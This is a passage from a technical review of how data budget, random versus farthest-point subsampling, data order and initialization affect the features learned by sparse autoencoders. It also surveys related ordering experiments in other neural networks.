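| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

Reconstruction got close to the reference much earlier. A BatchTopK SAE on Gemma with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$ had a loss recovered of 0.979 at 5 million activations, 0.985 at 50 million and 0.987 at 500 million. This metric makes the smallest run look somewhat closer to the reference than it was, since its unrecovered loss was still about 60% larger than the reference's.

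The latents of the smallest run were somewhat related to those of the reference. The encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. It's unclear how high the shared fraction could go, because there was no second full-length run to compare with the reference.

The runs may also have shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three example pairs of matched ReLU latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, this would almost never happen by chance. If so, latents that never activated would have kept the same starting weights in both SAEs and counted as perfect matches, which could explain some of the higher ReLU figures.

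### What else changed with the budget

Ghosh and colleagues state that they fixed the number of optimization steps, so that only the amount of data varied. They also state that they used each activation once, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed number of steps. In batches of 2,048, 500 million activations are enough for about 244,000 steps, but 5 million are enough for only about 2,400. To take as many steps, the 5-million-activation run would have had to use each activation about 100 times or shrink its batches to about 20 activations.

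The run on 5 million activations probably took more than 2,400 steps or had a shorter warm-up. The schedule raises the sparsity penalty over the first 5,000 steps, so a run of 2,400 steps would have ended with about half the intended penalty. A full-length run of the 16,384-latent ReLU SAE with half the strongest penalty had an L0 of 271, but with the strongest penalty the L0 was 83 after 5 million activations and 84 after 500 million. Either way, the rise from 2% to 29% may reflect more data, more training or both.

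Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how the number of distinct activations affects reconstruction when the total number of training examples is fixed. They replayed a stored set as often as necessary to reach that total. With 1.28 billion examples from Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with about 16,000 latents came within 0.005 of the best explained variance using only 20 million distinct activations, each replayed 64 times. An SAE eight times as wide needed 160 million distinct activations.

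Replay did not make up for having a very small set of distinct activations. With 128 million training examples in total, the narrower SAE explained 58% of the variance when 1 million were distinct and 64% when all of them were. Koriagin and colleagues point out that replay cannot introduce a feature that the stored set lacks. If activations were independent, a feature present in a share $p$ of them would be missing from a set of $U$ with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature on one token in ten million, that probability is 61% for 5 million activations and less than 1% for 50 million. Koriagin and colleagues did not match latents between runs, so it remains unknown whether replay leads to the same features as fresh data.

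In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, keeping fewer activations also improved mixing. Their Gemma sequences had 1,024 tokens, so keeping 1% left about ten activations from each, but the small run still drew on as many texts as the full one. With the illustrative correlation of 0.1 used earlier, ten activations from one text carry about as much information as five independent ones, and all 1,024 carry only about as much as ten. One percent of the data would then retain about half of the information about what a text's tokens have in common, which may be one reason reconstruction suffered so little. A latent active on only one token per text has no such redundancy and would lose 99% of its examples.

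### Choosing activations that are far apart

The alternative to random sampling was farthest-point sampling, a greedy method for choosing a varied subset. Suppose the task is to keep three of the five points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line.

1. Start with any point, say 1.
2. Add the point farthest from it, which is 10.
3. For each remaining point, measure the distance to the nearest point already kept. This is 1 for the points at 0 and 2, and 2 for the point at 3, so add 3.

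The result is 1, 3 and 10. *Core-sets for Fair and Diverse Data Summarization* (2023) states that no other subset of the same size can have a smallest gap more than twice as large. But the method picks the outlier at 10 whichever point it starts from, while a random choice of three includes it 60% of the time. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) describes this as the main difficulty in using the method on data with outliers.

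For activations, being an outlier often means being long. The squared distance between an activation $x$ and one already kept, $s$, is

$$\lVert x - s \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert s \rVert^2 - 2\langle x, s\rangle,$$

so unless $x$ points in much the same direction as $s$, the distance grows with the length of $x$. On Gemma, farthest-point sampling raised the average length by 29% when it kept 1% of the activations and by 19% when it kept 10%. Random sampling left the average unchanged.

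The next table compares the two methods for the BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents and $k = 80$. The three intervention tests come from SAEBench. Spurious correlation removal checks whether switching off a few latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. RAVEL checks whether an edit changes one attribute of a subject without changing the others. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where that latent activates.

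| Score | Random, 5 million | Farthest-point, 5 million | Random, 50 million | Farthest-point, 50 million | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.951 | 0.985 | 0.979 | 0.987 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.352 | 0.243 | 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.573 |
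| Automated interpretability | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.853 | 0.821 |
| L0 | 80 | 51 | 80 | 58 | 80 |

Random sampling did better on reconstruction and interventions. Farthest-point sampling did better on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons across all models, SAE types and budgets.

This result is harder to interpret because, as the last row shows, the farthest-point SAEs used far fewer latents per token on ordinary text than intended. BatchTopK's fixed threshold was probably set using unusually long activation vectors. Using fewer latents tends to worsen reconstruction and raise interpretability scores. Among the random SAEs at 50 million activations, the interpretability score was 0.835 with $k = 80$ and 0.778 with $k = 160$.

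A fairer comparison uses the farthest-point SAE with $k = 160$, which had an L0 of 116. Its interpretability score was 0.811, and a straight line between the two random SAEs gives 0.809 at that L0, so the advantage disappears. Its reconstruction was still no better than that of the random SAE with only 80 active latents. But sparsity doesn't explain the result for Matryoshka SAEs of the same width, where the farthest-point SAE with an L0 of 112 scored 0.855, higher than both random SAEs (0.851 and 0.831).

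Ghosh and colleagues do not report feature matching separately for farthest-point sampling. Their scores show that the choice of activations affects what an SAE can do, but do not measure how many of its features change.

### When subsampled runs should agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about random subsampling. Let $\bar D_1$ contain the normalized decoder vectors of an SAE trained on $N$ activations, and $\bar D_q$ those of an SAE trained on a random share $q$ of them. As $N$ grows with $q$ fixed,

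$$\min_{P}\ \lVert \bar D_q - \bar D_1 P \rVert_F \to 0 \quad \text{in probability},$$

where $P$ ranges over all ways of reordering the latents. The same holds for the encoder vectors. The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing and expected loss.
2. The average loss on each training set converges to that expected loss, uniformly over all possible weights.
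3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its own training set.
4. All SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same encoder and decoder directions, up to the numbering of latents, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

The first two assumptions are reasonable for random sampling from well-mixed text, although BatchTopK doesn't quite fit because its loss depends on the batch. Farthest-point sampling violates the second because it changes the distribution of the data. The third is doubtful because SAE losses have many local optima. The fourth fails wherever several sets of axes describe the same subspace equally well, which seems to be the case for many unstable latents.

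The proof shows that each run approaches the same best solution, and the argument isn't specific to subsampling. Under the same assumptions, runs with different starting weights or batch orders would also reach the same solution in the limit. Since SAEs with different starting weights still differ in many latents after billions of activations, either the assumptions fail in practice or real training runs are still far from the limit.

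### Other texts and other seeds

In a study of GPT-2 posted on an online forum, changing the source of the text altered the features more than changing the seed did. The study compared 73 SAEs by matching each latent to the one in another SAE whose decoder vector had the highest cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if that similarity passed a fixed threshold. The table covers TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents. OpenWebText contains web pages, TinyStories contains simple children's stories, and the Pile and RedPajama contain many kinds of text.

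| What differed | Shared latents |
|---|---|
| Seed, both on OpenWebText | 55% |
| Seed, both on TinyStories | 56% |
| Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories or Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |

Although the SAEs for the Pile and RedPajama had the same seed, they shared only about half as many latents as two SAEs trained on the same texts with different seeds. If the seed set the starting weights, having the same ones did not make up for the difference in data. The author also found that only about 70% of latents matched between the SAE at 100 million tokens of training and at 400 million, although the loss hardly changed. Some of the mismatch at Ghosh and colleagues' small budgets may likewise come from latents that keep changing long after reconstruction has levelled off.

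These figures don't measure the effect of order, because reordering a corpus keeps all of its text. Children's stories contain no source code or legal prose, so an SAE trained on them cannot learn the corresponding features, whatever order the stories come in.

### The same activations in another order

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M in eight runs. Six runs had different starting weights and different shuffles. The other two started from the same encoder and decoder weights and differed only in their shuffles, a comparison missing from the dispute over archetypal SAEs. All eight runs read the same stream and shuffled it in chunks of a million activations, so an activation could move by at most about 244 steps in a run of 48,800.

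Li's main results compare attribution graphs rather than counts of shared latents. These graphs estimate how each latent at one layer affects each latent at the next. To compare two runs, Li rewrote the vectors of one as sparse combinations of the other's vectors and measured how much of the first run's graph this reproduced. Between runs with different starting weights, the score was 0.85 when the combinations could use every latent of the second run, but it dropped by 0.38 when they could use only those active on the same token. For the two runs that differed only in data order, the drop was 0.34.

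If those two runs had learned the same latents, the same ones would have been active and the score would not have dropped. This is direct evidence that even a local reordering changes what an SAE learns. Reconstruction stayed almost the same, with between 10.90% and 10.94% of the variance left unexplained at the first layer in all eight runs. But we can't tell from the drop how many features changed, because most of it came from latents just below the TopK cutoff, where a slight difference in a latent's vectors can decide whether it is active. There was also only one such pair, and both of its runs were shuffled equally well, so the effect of a poorer shuffle is still unmeasured.

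## Ordering experiments on other neural networks

Li's two SAEs with the same starting weights show that reordering activations can change what an SAE learns, but not how this happens or how strong the effect can become. Researchers have studied both questions in networks that classify images, do arithmetic or predict text, though their results apply to SAEs only by analogy.

### Why two gradient steps do not commute

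Suppose a network with weights $w$ takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, with step size $\eta$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients at $w$, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. The first step moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$. To first order, the gradient on B is then

$$g_B(w - \eta g_A) \approx g_B - \eta H_B g_A,$$

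so the first step has shifted it by $-\eta H_B g_A$. After both steps the weights are about $w - \eta(g_A + g_B) + \eta^2 H_B g_A$. In the opposite order the last term is $\eta^2 H_A g_B$, and the two results differ by

$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B g_A - H_A g_B).$$

*The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that for smooth losses the error of this formula is at most of order $\eta^3$. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tested the formula on small image classifiers and found that the measured gap was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted one at step sizes up to 0.01.

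For the earlier pair of quadratic losses, $(w-1)^2/2$ and $(w+1)^2/2$, both second derivatives are 1, so the predicted gap is $-2\eta^2$, or $-0.02$ at step size 0.1. From a starting weight of 0, training on A then B gives $-0.01$, and B then A gives 0.01, so the later batch has slightly more influence. With several weights, the gap can also depend on the starting point. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) shows that, for quadratic losses, this happens when the two curvature matrices do not commute.

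### When the shifts cancel and when they accumulate

If A comes before B half the time, the average of the two results contains the term

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}(H_B g_A + H_A g_B) = \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla\langle g_A, g_B\rangle,$$

which slightly favours weights where the two gradients agree. Shuffling does not remove this term. What remains is half the gap between the two orders, with a plus sign for one order and a minus sign for the other. With a fresh shuffle in every epoch the sign is random, so these contributions add up like a random walk, and after 400 epochs their sum is about 20 times a single one. If the same order repeats, the sign never changes and the sum can reach 400 times a single contribution, provided the gradients and Hessians change slowly.

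*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) points out that smaller effects of order can remain even when $H_B g_A - H_A g_B$ is zero. The formula also becomes less reliable over many steps. Sweeney used it to predict which order of two datasets would give a language model the lower loss on a third. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For instruction tuning, the prediction was right 98.1% of the time with one step per dataset and 73.1% with 20. In a longer test on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 81.5% at 20 steps to 65.3% at 50.

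Kwapong trained classifiers on one task and then on another for about 400 steps. The size of $H_B g_A - H_A g_B$ early in the second task had a rank correlation of 0.68 to 0.83 with the final effect of order on the first task's loss. When the network had learned its tasks to only 78% accuracy, the correlation was 0.03 or 0.29, depending on the setup. The formula explains why order matters, but it probably can't predict which of an SAE's latents a particular order would change, because many of them are half-learned for much of training.

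### Four orders of the same sums

The most dramatic result comes from LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*. A small transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 9973, meaning that the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9973. It trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, in batches of 256, and LeDoux tested it on a million others. Training ran for 5,000 epochs or until test accuracy reached 99.5%. Four runs used the same starting weights and the same examples, in different orders:

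| Order | How LeDoux arranged the examples | Test accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the remainder of the first number after division by 99, then by the number itself; same order every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Fixed random | One random order, reused every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Fresh shuffle | A new random order every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by answer | By the correct answer; same order every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

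Guessing gives 0.01%. The network with fresh shuffling memorized its training pairs but did not learn the rule. The network with sorted answers did neither. Each of the sorted batches contained only eight or nine consecutive answers, so every step pushed the output towards answers that were wrong for the next batch.

Order also affected how the network represented numbers. A network can do modular addition by placing each number $a$ on a circle at an angle of $360° \times Fa/9973$, because adding numbers then means adding angles. The frequency $F$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 9972 wind around the circle. There are 4,986 distinct frequencies, all equally suitable, and a trained network usually combines several. With the stride order, $F = 101$ was the strongest frequency by epoch 3, followed by its multiples 202, 404 and 808. LeDoux had predicted 101 by rounding 9973/99. With strides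 of 50 and 150, the strongest frequencies were 199 and 66, also as predicted.

The makeup of the batches explains the frequency 101. The stride order puts first numbers that are 99 apart next to each other. At this frequency, a difference of 99 is almost exactly one full turn of the circle, so all the first numbers in a batch lie at nearly the same point on it.

The frequency 101 was also the strongest with five other seeds, even though each seed changed both the starting weights and the training pairs. This held even in the one run of the six that stalled at 20% to 25% accuracy. This is good evidence that the order selected the representation. The evidence is weaker for the fixed random order, where the strongest frequency was 2205 early on and 3234 at the end. LeDoux reports these frequencies for only one seed, which set both the weights and the order, so either could have determined them.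 Networks trained in a fixed random order learned the task with all six seeds, but LeDoux ran the fresh shuffle with only one seed.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shift between consecutive steps, because reordering the examples also changes which ones share a batch. LeDoux trained with a version of Adam, so grouping alone can change the updates, as in the earlier calculation for a rare language. LeDoux doesn't distinguish the effects of grouping and sequence. Keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their order would separate them.

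Order mattered much less when data was plentiful. LeDoux repeated the comparison modulo 97 with about a quarter of all pairs and five seeds per order, and every run learned the task. With strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), the fixed random order needed 230 epochs and fresh shuffling needed 253. With a tenth of that weight decay, they needed 1,206 and 1,776 epochs.

### What the 85% figure measures

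LeDoux states that order accounts for about 85% of the gradient norm, even with fresh shuffling. The measurement has four steps:

1. Average the gradients over one epoch in the order under study.
2. Return to the weights at the start of that epoch and run three epochs in new random orders.
3. Average the gradients of those three epochs to get a direction that should depend little on order.
4. Split the first gradient into a part along that direction and a perpendicular remainder, which LeDoux attributes to order.

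The reported figure is the squared length of the remainder divided by the squared length of the whole gradient. It was 83% for the stride order, 84% for the fixed random order, 87% for fresh shuffling and 89% for sorted answers. A figure of 85% means the remainder is about 2.4 times as long as the other part of the gradient.

Suppose every epoch contributes a steady part of length 1 and an order-dependent part of length 2.4. After 100 epochs the steady parts add up to 100. With fresh shuffling, the order-dependent parts point in unrelated directions and add up to only about 24, which is 5% of the squared length of the total. In a fixed order they add up to 240, and their share is 85%, the same as in a single epoch. A large share in each epoch therefore doesn't imply a large effect on the final weights. The measured shares were almost the same in runs that succeeded and runs that failed.

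The remainder also includes noise unrelated to useful structure in the order. Averaging only three shuffled epochs leaves some of their noise in the reference direction, which makes the remainder look larger. If the noise in different epochs is independent, the 87% for fresh shuffling would be about 74% with a perfect reference. LeDoux, however, calls the measured values lower bounds.

A second measurement seems less reliable. LeDoux estimated the shift $\eta H_B g_A$ directly and found it to be 30 to 55 times as long as the gradient in all runs except the one with sorted answers. The estimate compares the gradient on B before and after moving the weights a distance of 0.0001. Dropout, which switches off random units on each pass, was active, so if the two passes switched off different units, most of the difference would be dropout noise. The reported sizes fit this explanation, since they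 imply that this move changed the gradient by about its own length. The accuracy and frequency results do not depend on this measurement.

### Curricula and balanced orders

Most earlier work on data order tested curricula, which usually present easy examples first. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. Each classifier's training set started small and grew according to one of 180 schedules, with easy, hard or randomly chosen images first. In standard training on two common image collections, none of these three orders beat ordinary shuffling by a significant margin. Presenting hard images first made the networks learn those images earlier, so order changed the course of learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

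Easy-first orders helped when the labels were noisy or when training lasted at most 1,760 steps instead of 35,200. Wu and colleagues designed the short runs to imitate training on datasets too large for repeated passes, as SAE datasets usually are. Their results do not contradict LeDoux's, because Wu and colleagues reshuffled the examples within each stage, so most shifts between steps could cancel.

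Results for language models are mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) shuffled the text that a curriculum had used up to its best checkpoint, then trained again on the shuffled text. In three such comparisons, the ordered version did better. But the performance of these curricula had peaked early and then dropped, and picking the best checkpoint favours the ordered run. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), Pythia models went through the same phases of learning under random order and three linguistic curricula. Random order gave noisier gradients in the smaller models, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. Sorting by linguistic difficulty also partly sorted the text by source, so their effects can't be separated in this study.

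*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found that fine-tuning in random order usually reached the same best score as fine-tuning with a curriculum, but scores varied more between epochs. In one epoch, the model trained in random order generated 15 network designs and none of them worked, which never happened with the curriculum.

*GraB* (2022) uses gradient-balanced ordering, which arranges examples by their gradients rather than by difficulty. It subtracts the previous epoch's average gradient from each example's gradient, then gives each example a plus or minus sign so that the signed sum stays small. Examples with a plus go towards the front of the next epoch and those with a minus towards the back. This takes little extra memory, and in the paper's experiments training and validation results improved faster than with random reshuffling.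 *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) extends the method to several machines. LeDoux cites GraB as evidence that useful orders exist outside arithmetic, but GraB makes gradients cancel sooner and doesn't steer the network towards any particular representation.

### Order and initialization varied separately

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models of 300 million parameters in each of three conditions. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would give about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the pattern suggests that either source alone can produce most of the variation.

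If the same is true of SAEs, the seed studies with a fixed batch order have already captured most of the disagreement between runs, and changing only the order would produce nearly as much disagreement. Li's result fits this, because the attribution-graph score fell almost as much when the two SAEs differed only in their shuffles as when SAEs also started from different weights.

Two other studies of language models are compatible with this but less informative. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark scores between models with 1.3 billion parameters even when only their initialization varied. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training in small Pythia models. The broad pattern stayed the same when either the initialization or the data order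 changed. Changing the order caused slightly more variation, but the comparison used only a few seeds.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) report the largest test of how the two factors combine. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about distances, angles and other relations between cities, then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. The losses before fine-tuning were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Training a weak model to imitate a strong one's internal vectors raised its accuracy, while training it to imitate the strong model's outputs did not. Models with nearly equal loss had therefore learned representations of different quality, and the same could be true of SAEs.

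Yang and Park then trained a network with every combination of initialization and data order from ten runs. A run's original score correlated only weakly with how well its initialization did under other orders (−0.12) and how well its order did from other initializations (0.02). They conclude that success depends on the combination, which would explain why searching for a good order without considering the initialization can fail.

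However, with only one run per combination, chance could produce the same pattern. An undated model card, *Grokking on modular addition*, describes two runs with the same seed, settings and data that learned different sets of frequencies, four in one and five in the other. It attributes this to tiny rounding differences on the graphics processor that grew over 40,000 steps. A test of data order therefore needs some exact repeats to show how much runs differ when nothing has changed. None of Li's eight runs exactly repeated another, so some of the difference between the two runs that shared starting weights may be due to rounding.

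### How far the results carry over to SAEs

LeDoux's fixed orders had an effect because they repeated hundreds of times. Most SAEs for language models see each activation once, so no order repeats. Shifts could still accumulate if one kind of text regularly followed another, as in a corpus that alternates between code and news. Shuffling the documents would remove that pattern.

Some SAEs train for several epochs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) used 500 million tokens and took most of its SAEs from the second epoch. The SAE in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained for 100 epochs on image activations. The example code for archetypal SAEs reads its data in stored order every time, as in LeDoux's fixed orders. Nobody seems to have tested whether such repetition has a detectable effect on the latents.

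The choice of frequency resembles what happens in SAEs more closely than the jump in accuracy does. Thousands of frequencies solve modular addition equally well, and the stride order selected one of them. Similarly, an SAE ends up with one of the equally good sets of axes discussed earlier. The jump in accuracy depended on very sparse data and a task with an exact rule. SAEs reconstruct their inputs and usually have plenty of data, so their training is more like the smaller problem, where order mainly changed the speed of learning. Features that appear in only a few documents may be an exception.

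Sparsity limits how much batches can interfere with each other. In a TopK SAE without an auxiliary loss, a gradient step changes only the shared decoder bias and the latents active on the batch. If no latent is active on both A and B, then $H_B g_A$ is zero except for the part that involves this bias, and the two steps nearly commute as long as the same latents stay active. Large, well-mixed batches activate mostly the same latents, so their steps interfere. But a long run of news text would barely change a latent that is active only on code.

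Kwapong found a similar contrast in classifiers of handwritten digits. Learning a new pair of digits lowered accuracy on the old pair by an average of 35 percentage points when both tasks used the same two outputs, and by 1.3 points when each task had its own outputs.

No published SAE project seems to have used a curriculum that orders activations by difficulty. The nearest precedent, *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), instead increases sparsity during training, lowering the number of active units from 100 to 15 over the first half of the epochs so that every unit can learn. He and colleagues later used a similar schedule for Llama Scope. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses the features of a trained SAE to order a language model's training examples.
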